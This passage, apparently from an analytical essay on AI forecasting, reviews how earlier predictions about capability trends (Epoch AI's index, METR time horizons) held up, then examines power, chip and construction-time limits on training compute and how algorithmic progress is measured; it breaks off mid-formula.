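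The arithmetic behind these dates is sound, and the little public evidence supports them. The chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 had already reached parity. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed a similar result for its Composer 1.5 model. The article extends this to frontier developers in general, but one coding model is not enough evidence for that. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still short of parity in late 2025, but probably not by much.

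Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The New York Times estimate of just under 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is about five times GPT-4.5's likely total, so that forecast seems right. You's forecast that nobody would complete a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027 has also held so far, though narrowly.

The forecast about capabilities was less accurate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) suggested in December that the limits on reasoning training meant the exceptional progress of 2024 and 2025 "could soon slow down". Testing this requires a measure that covers models from before and after the forecast.

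### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. Models have taken different tests of different difficulty, so Epoch AI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

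Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The ECI's units are arbitrary. As Globaia explains, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the index.

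Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI first estimated that progress accelerated in April 2024, five months before o1, from about 8 points a year to 15. In April 2026, it tested this acceleration more carefully by comparing how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, forecast progress. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process.

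A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models immediately jumped in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only a year of data from before reasoning models. It also differs from most reasoning training because it gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reasoning training works best.

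In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the trend line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models rises 6. Each line is a linear fit to the models that set a record within their group, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model.

The lower rate hides an uneven history, as the scores of individual models show.

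| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 11.1 | 11 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 12.5 | 15 |

GPT-4 was so far ahead that almost a year passed before another model narrowly beat it. In the following year, models without reasoning improved by about 11 points. The flat year after GPT-4 therefore accounts for part of the difference between 6 and 14 points a year, and it helps explain why the first estimate put the break before o1. The last non-reasoning models may also have gained from the new method, since developers could train them on text written by reasoning models. It is harder to dismiss the jump at o1-preview's release, when the reasoning line was already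 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, according to that week's *The Epoch Brief*. The trend line gives 168 for that date, with a 90 percent interval of about 164 to 174 for the next record. The model is therefore at the top of the expected range and five months ahead of the line. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. If the non-reasoning line had continued, the best score would have been about 146, and the line would not have reached 174 until 2031.

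The record rose from 153 to 174 in the year after November 2025, 1.5 times the increase the trend implied, so the forecast of a slowdown in 2026 was wrong on this measure. It is less clear how much useful work this increase represents. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

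### METR's time horizon

METR's measure uses a more natural unit, the time a task takes human experts. METR records or estimates this time for each of a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is usually the task length at which it has a 50% success rate.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
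| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The first three figures come from a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the last two from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. At 80 percent, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes.

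The trend sped up here as well. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizons of the newest models are much harder to estimate. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to test it. The central estimates imply that the horizon doubled every 76 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, but the interval allows anything from 37 to 150 days. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

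The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects every task equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. However, the public data can't rule out a bias that grows with task length, which would change the slope. This could happen, for instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people.

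### Who saw the switch coming

The main ideas behind o1 were public before its release. Research from 2021 and 2023, which Ord cites, had found that 1,000 times as much inference compute could replace about 100 times as much training compute. Noam Brown of OpenAI traces the idea to his earlier work on poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) points out that training costs had grown rapidly while an answer from ChatGPT still cost less than a penny. Inference therefore had a lot of room to grow. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023.

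This identified an opportunity but did not forecast its size or date. The cost-ceiling forecasts of 2018 to 2022 projected the size of training runs and left out what developers might gain by using more compute for each answer.

People who tracked only pretraining made two errors. They expected GPT-5 to continue the pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute, but it used less than GPT-4.5. They also treated the largest training run as a guide to the best model, which it no longer was. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while growth of fivefold a year would have given 56 times. The largest training run mostly kept to that trend, with Grok 4 using about 25 times GPT-4's compute. But on the ECI, Grok 4 scored slightly below o3-pro, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, and three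 points below GPT-5, which followed a month later.

Forecasters who noticed the new method also made mistakes. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that large increases in RL might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and the central estimates put eight hours about half a year later. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated progress. In January 2026 she predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By March, after Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

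### One trend or a one-off gain

On one reading, reasoning training is the latest in a series of methods that keep AI progress going, much as new kinds of hardware kept computing costs falling. Pretraining became the more expensive way to improve a model, so developers switched to reasoning training, and capability began to rise faster. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". On this view, developers will go back to pretraining once the two methods offer similar returns.

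Ord thinks developers got a large gain from scaling up RL that they can't repeat. He estimates that an improvement the size of one GPT generation takes 100 times the pretraining compute, 1,000 times the inference compute or a million times the RL compute. The first million-fold increase in RL compute at most doubled the cost of training, but the next would multiply it by about a million. Another 100-fold increase would provide only a third of a generation's improvement. Most further gains would then have to come from longer chains of thought, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

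Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes through longer outputs, but disputes both the 10,000-fold figure and the permanence of the cost. Ord's slopes come from a few points on OpenAI's charts and can change with better algorithms. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one. Epoch AI also estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

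Falling prices help people who want last year's capability, but the newest capability can stay expensive. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54 per task, and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. The tasks cost this much even though Fable 5.2 had a lower price per token than its predecessor. Computing capacity also limits how quickly inference per task can grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, giving every existing task 100 times as much inference would take three years, even if nobody used AI for anything new.

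The 2026 scores are evidence against a rapid slowdown, but they don't establish that reasoning training itself still has much room to grow. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute suggests that at least one developer has returned to larger training runs, RL methods have probably improved, and models use more compute per answer. Any of these could have kept the index rising after growth in reasoning training slowed. If reasoning training now uses about as much compute as pretraining at most leading developers, the next tenfold increase in it will require several times as much total compute, and therefore more chips and electricity.

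## Power, chips and construction time

A developer that wants ten times as much training compute now has to wait for chip factories, buildings and power plants. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much electricity, how many chips and how much data one developer could get for a single training run in 2030. It also estimated how large a run can be before delays inside the computer stop it from finishing in time. Each of these four limits implies a maximum run size, and the lowest maximum is the largest feasible run, as in the strict production function where the scarcest input sets the output.

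| Input | Supply for one training run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Up to nine months of sequential steps | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

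A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough to power roughly a million American homes. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year from 2024, they would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. On a logarithmic scale, this is also the middle of the range of compute that power across several sites would allow. The middles of the ranges for chips, data and latency are higher. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030, with power the first limit reached and chips the next. This is slightly optimistic, because all four limits have to be high enough at once, and the chance of that can't be greater than the chance that the power limit is high enough.

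### The power calculation

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts (MW) for the whole cluster. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but three changes reduce the power it needs:

- Chips had been doing 28 percent more work per watt each year, which gives about a fourfold gain by 2030.
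- Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles the work per watt.
- Runs had been getting 20 percent longer each year, which makes them three times as long by 2030. A longer run spreads the same energy over more days.

power = 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 27 MW × 200 ≈ 6 GW

If training runs stayed at Llama 3.1's 72 days, they would need 17 GW of power. The Grand Coulee Dam, the largest power plant in the United States, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

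Epoch AI thought a single site could reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Northern Virginia, the largest data centre hub in the United States, had about 5 GW spread across nearly 300 data centres. OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning a campus that might grow to 5 GW. At that size, it would need more than 300 days to complete the 2030 training run.

Epoch AI estimated that a training run spread over several US sites could get about 8 GW of power by 2030. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would grow to about 90 GW by 2030 at 15 percent a year. Uses other than AI would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The estimate assumes that the largest company would have a third of this and put 80 percent of its share into one run.

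That is enough for a 6 GW run, but only narrowly. The 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small errors in the growth rates change it a lot. If total capacity grew 12 percent a year instead of 15, only about 19 GW would be left for AI and 5 GW for the run.

Distance between the sites is less of a problem. The data centres have to combine their results after each batch of training examples. Signals take about 110 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, that allows a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Cable capacity matters more. One network switch of the kind available in 2024 would limit the run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, but companies can install many switches in parallel at a small fraction of the cost of the chips.

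### Chips and the latency wall

Epoch AI calculated that the 2030 training run would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the global supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not silicon wafers, limited the supply of AI chips in 2024. Those H100s would use only about 5 percent of the wafer capacity of one generation of production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. But manufacturers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026. Packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, was also scarce. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to expand it by 60 percent a year through 2026. Epoch AI projected from these plans that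 the number of AI chips produced would grow 30 to 100 percent a year. New chips would also get 44 percent faster each year, so the total computing power of the chips produced would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year.

The fourth limit, latency, comes from steps that chips can't do in parallel. A model processes each batch one layer at a time, forwards and then backwards, and each layer takes at least about 120 microseconds however many chips share the work. Larger models have more layers and need more batches. With 60 million tokens in a batch, the largest model that could finish training in nine months has about 700 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP by the Chinchilla rule. Slower communication between servers lowers the limit, but even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is 15 times the compute of the projected run.

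### The assumptions in late 2026

| Quantity | Epoch AI's 2024 assumption | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest site | 1–5 GW by 2030 | About 1.2 GW in November 2026 |
| Power of all AI data centres | About 30 GW in the US by 2030 | About 30 GW worldwide by the end of 2025 |
| Growth in work per watt | 28% a year | About 40% a year |
| Growth in computing power of new chips | 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
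| Share of AI capacity used by the largest run | 26% | About 2.5% in 2025 |

The largest site by power is the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 1,037 MW of capacity for its computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads add roughly a fifth. Colossus 2 in Memphis has slightly less power, at 946 MW, but the most computing capacity of any known site, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Including overheads, its power capacity is about 880 watts per H100-equivalent, roughly half of what Epoch AI assumed in 2024.

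The total power figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page of short findings. It shows the clearest error in the 2024 forecast, although the figure is for the world and the forecast was for one country. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that power for data centres would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected, but AI companies built much faster than that. OpenAI's capacity alone grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. A separate calculation gives a similar world total of more than 25 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips sold would draw over 10 GW by themselves, and chips account for about 40 percent of a data centre's power.

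Faster efficiency gains also reduce the power needed. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, chips would do about 7.5 times as much work per watt after six years, instead of four times. The 2030 run would then need 3 GW instead of 6. If the 40 percent already includes the gain from 8-bit numbers, the two changes cancel out and the run still needs 6 GW.

The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW of computing hardware in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with overheads. That is close to the lower estimate and below the recent trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site would have about 3.6 GW of computing hardware by then.

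We can already see this slowdown because large data centres take so long to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years, so a project that starts in early 2027 will probably open too late to set a record in mid-2028. Epoch AI counts from the first land clearing or construction it sees in satellite images or permits, so the 2.1 years leave out finding a site and much of the work of arranging power.

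Schedules for existing sites can still change. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would set a record of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and that the record would stand until October 2027. By November, Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million.

Epoch AI's chip forecast has done better than its power forecast. Growth in chip sales has been in the upper half of the projected range, whereas a worsening shortage of memory or packaging would have held sales below that range. Shortages may still have kept sales below demand.

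### What is scarce now

Developers are short of working computers of every kind, so GPU rental prices have risen. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

Rental prices can't show whether chips or power limit the supply of computing, because a renter gets both. A power shortage alone would leave chips in storage, while a chip shortage alone would leave finished buildings with power standing empty. Evidence from one large cloud company, CoreWeave, suggests there is no general power shortage. It said in May 2025 that installing delivered hardware took about three months, and by late that year the time had fallen to weeks. Companies also keep buying chips. According to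 Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Power does limit growth at particular sites. The Information reported that Oracle wanted up to 20 buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, but the grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines were built, which would take several years. Transformers were so hard to get that an OpenAI manager had almost considered assembling them in-house. The eight buildings were due to reach 1.2 GW by mid-2026. In November their computing hardware had 824 MW of power, or roughly 1.15 GW with overheads.

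Some analysts think grid connections are the main constraint on the whole industry. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the United States has enough energy but can't connect new plants and data centres quickly enough. Grid operators have to study how each project would change the flow of power, and the median wait for a new power plant has risen from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Goldman Sachs warned that the power shortage could severely restrict the AI industry's growth (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that such claims are overstated.

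The best argument for Epoch AI's position is that electricity is cheap compared with chips. In its 2024 estimates, building and running a gas plant to power an H100 would add about $6,000 to the cost of a $30,000 chip, even with carbon capture. The cost of power would rise to about 40 percent of the cost of the chips by 2030, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. A company that loses money every month its chips sit idle can afford to pay far more than the usual price for power, and it can avoid the queue for the grid by building its own plant. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 intend to build their own plants. In 2024, Epoch AI thought that no planned power station was likely to support an on-site data centre of more than 3 GW by 2030.

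Private power plants shift the shortage to the factories that make turbines. Dwarkesh points out in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that a new turbine or transformer factory pays for itself only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s to meet a boom in electricity demand, and when the boom collapsed, the excess capacity nearly bankrupted some of them. AI companies could reduce this risk by paying in advance, but they would have to commit money for much longer than they do for chips.

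Political resistance is harder to overcome with money. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that transmission lines take about ten years to complete and often meet opposition. It also noted that two utilities were trying to limit Amazon's purchases from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to 300 MW instead of 960 MW. Epoch did not model opposition to particular sites separately.

Power looks like a more serious constraint a few years ahead. If the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips do 40 percent more work per watt each year, power demand grows about 1.8-fold a year. From 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would pass 50 GW at the end of 2026, 95 GW at the end of 2027 and 170 GW at the end of 2028, with 75 GW added in 2028 alone. Rui Ma, who writes about Chinese technology, reports that the United States added 51 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while China added 429 GW. OpenAI has asked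 the US government for 100 GW of new capacity a year. Some of the demand will come from data centres outside the United States, but American developers could not meet most of it at home at the 2024 rate of construction.

Money could also run short. After studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But in June it had calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need savings, loans or new investors to cover the difference.

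None of these shortages yet sets a hard limit on the size of one training run. If Colossus 2 were used for a single run for three months at 40 percent utilisation, it could perform about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But developers are dividing scarce capacity among training, experiments and paying customers, so the binding constraint in late 2026 is total operating capacity. Chip production and construction appear to limit its growth worldwide, while grid connections appear to determine which American sites can expand. The evidence for that ranking is thin because few companies disclose how many of their chips are waiting for power.

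To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, developers would have to increase training compute about 3.8-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level. That is slower than the trend since 2020, so the 2024 forecast can still come true. One developer would also have to use a much larger share of the world's chips for a single run than anyone did in 2025.

### Two growth rates for the same quantity

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity from AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October, it reported 2.5-fold growth a year since 2024. Over four years, the January rate would give 119-fold growth and the October rate 39-fold.

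The January result comes from a line fitted to the computing power of chips sold each quarter, the same quantity as in October, although the January page describes it as growth in the total available capacity. Most of the difference between the two results comes from the starting date. Only the January line includes the year after ChatGPT's release, when there was a rush to buy chips. Adding up the sales in the January data gives a 5.9-fold increase over that year, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023.

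A change in coverage may also have raised the January figure. The data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin in 2024. Epoch AI judged their earlier sales too small to matter, estimating that the three companies made up less than 10 percent of production in the first quarter of that year. In its own table, however, they account for about 25 percent of the computing power sold in that quarter. Some of the increase was real growth, since Amazon and AMD had new chips, but some may only reflect companies Epoch AI had not counted before.

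The January estimate had a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The later figure falls outside that interval because the interval was calculated on the assumption of a single growth rate for the whole period.

A forecaster who wants to project supply should prefer the shorter period, because 2023 was unusual for a known reason. However, the shorter period provides less data and makes the forecast more sensitive to product cycles. Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before the Rubin chips, whose sales had not yet appeared in Nvidia's accounts in July.

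### Longer lead times

Larger investments in computing take longer to plan and build. In an essay based on spending up to mid-2025, Epoch AI used this to forecast a slowdown.

| Developer's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
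| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes. Epoch AI argued that because returns are so uncertain, investors will pay for a smaller expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next one, rather than commit a trillion dollars at once. Each decision therefore has to wait for the previous project, and each project takes longer than the last.

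OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its spending had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035. If each tenfold increase added just one year, the date would move only to 2032 or 2033, so the delays must accumulate from one expansion to the next. We can roughly reproduce the 2035 date by assuming that each 2.2-fold expansion takes four months longer than the one before.

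The essay is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Near the end, it gives eight months for each tenfold increase, with four months as a plausible alternative. The same rough calculation then puts the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2034 and 2032, respectively.

The best reply to the claim that longer lead times slow growth is that they do so only if investors wait for results. If investors order the next data centre before the previous one opens, they can make up for a longer lead time by ordering earlier, and capacity can keep growing at the same rate. So far, investors have not waited. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing even faster, at fourfold a year. Both rates are well above the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI expected to slow.

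Some lead times have also become shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The essay predicted that Meta's Hyperion campus would be ready in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects January 2028. These cases weaken the forecast more for the next two years than for later years. No developer has yet reached the scale at which it must wait four to five years for a chip factory built mainly for its own use.

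### Training runs that can't keep getting longer

Longer training runs will stop adding to the growth of training compute once they reach their limit of about nine months. The limit comes from a trade-off between training for longer and using newer chips and methods. For a model with a fixed release date, it is

effective compute ∝ T × e^(−gT)

T is the length of the run in years, and g is the combined growth rate of hardware and methods on a natural log scale. A longer run increases the first factor but reduces the second, because the run has to start earlier before release, with older chips and methods. The product is largest when T = 1/g.

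Epoch AI assumed that methods improve threefold a year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. That makes the combined growth rate, g, about 1.4 per year and the best length for a training run 8.6 months. On the central estimate, runs reach this length in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The best length for a training run depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. If that pace is tenfold a year, Epoch AI's more recent best guess, the best length falls to 4.6 months, which the longest runs may already have reached. A shorter run needs more power to do the same work. If the 2024 forecast's other assumptions hold, limiting the 2030 run to 4.6 months raises the power it needs from 6 GW to about 9 GW.

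However, some improvements don't require a developer to start again. Tenfold progress includes better data and better reasoning training, which a developer can apply to a model it has already pretrained. A developer can also add new chips during a run, which is why Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its calculation. For a developer that makes these upgrades, the formula overstates the disadvantage of starting with older methods and hardware, so longer runs make more sense than it implies.

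The best objection to the forecast as a whole is still that world chip production may not keep up with developers, who can increase the number of chips per run about 2.6-fold a year. If the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and each chip gets 44 percent faster, the number of chips sold grows only about 1.7-fold. A developer could then sustain 2.6-fold growth only by taking chips from other uses or other companies.

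### The leading labs' share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply has grown. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had at least a million by then. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute operating worldwide. It puts that worldwide total at about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

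A company can grow faster than the total only while its share is small. The time left is

years = log(final share ÷ current share) ÷ log(labs' growth ÷ world growth)

The first two columns of the table give the yearly growth of the two companies' compute and of the world's. In Epoch AI's example, these are fourfold and threefold.

| Two labs | World | From 20% to 40% of world compute | From 20% to 80% |
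|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

With the October estimate of growth in chip sales, the labs would reach 80 percent in about three years instead of five if they kept growing fourfold. They may run out of available compute well before 80 percent, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it for their own models, advertising and recommendations. Google also rents capacity to Anthropic, so some of its share is available to the labs.

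Once the labs hold most of the available chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total supply. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require total AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Spending had been growing about 70 percent a year. A trillion dollars is close to 1 percent of the world economy, so a few more doublings would be possible only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

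One good reply is that chipmakers and cloud companies may expand faster because the labs are willing to pay. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and labs that grow that quickly can finance a good deal of new construction. Another good reply is that a lab can keep increasing training compute for some time after its total compute slows, by giving training a larger share. The largest run in 2025 used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. A larger share for training leaves less compute for customers, who bring in the revenue, and for the experiments that improve algorithms.

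Growth would continue after the labs reached their limit. Even if spending on chips stayed flat, companies would keep adding new and better chips to those they already had. If supply kept growing at the rate measured since 2024, the labs' compute would rise 2.5-fold a year, compared with the fourfold growth OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025.

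## Algorithmic progress when compute slows

If the leading labs' compute growth falls from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, a forecaster has to decide whether algorithmic progress slows too. Many forecasts assume slower compute growth but the same rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, among the forecasts that expect steady efficiency gains at any level of compute.

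That assumption may be too optimistic, because some methods save a lot of compute only in large training runs and researchers need compute to find new methods. It may also be too pessimistic, because AI systems could take over enough of the research to speed it up.

### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers measure how much more capable models have become, subtract the part that extra training compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this formula:

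capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, where each generation used a single training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

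This estimate is very sensitive to k. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
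|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All of training, judged by time horizon | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | All of training, judged by benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | All of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

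The pretraining estimates are lower partly because they leave out later stages such as reasoning training. Even Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold total gain may be too high, because large runs and better methods arrived together. A later correction for this could lower the total about tenfold.

### Gains that grow with scale

Most such estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and since revised. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by working out how much each innovation had contributed.

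The researchers started with ablations, in which they took a modern model, undid one improvement, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. They varied five components, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) and how the model represents word order. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute.

They also compared the modern design, a Transformer, with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. All the improvements together, including the change of design, cut the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for sparse models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

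Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. A Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 needed more compute than a modern one, but as compute increased, the error of both fell at about the same rate. The LSTM's error fell more slowly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times to reach a lower one.

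A difference in slope makes the saving grow with scale. Suppose the reducible error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is compute. Then

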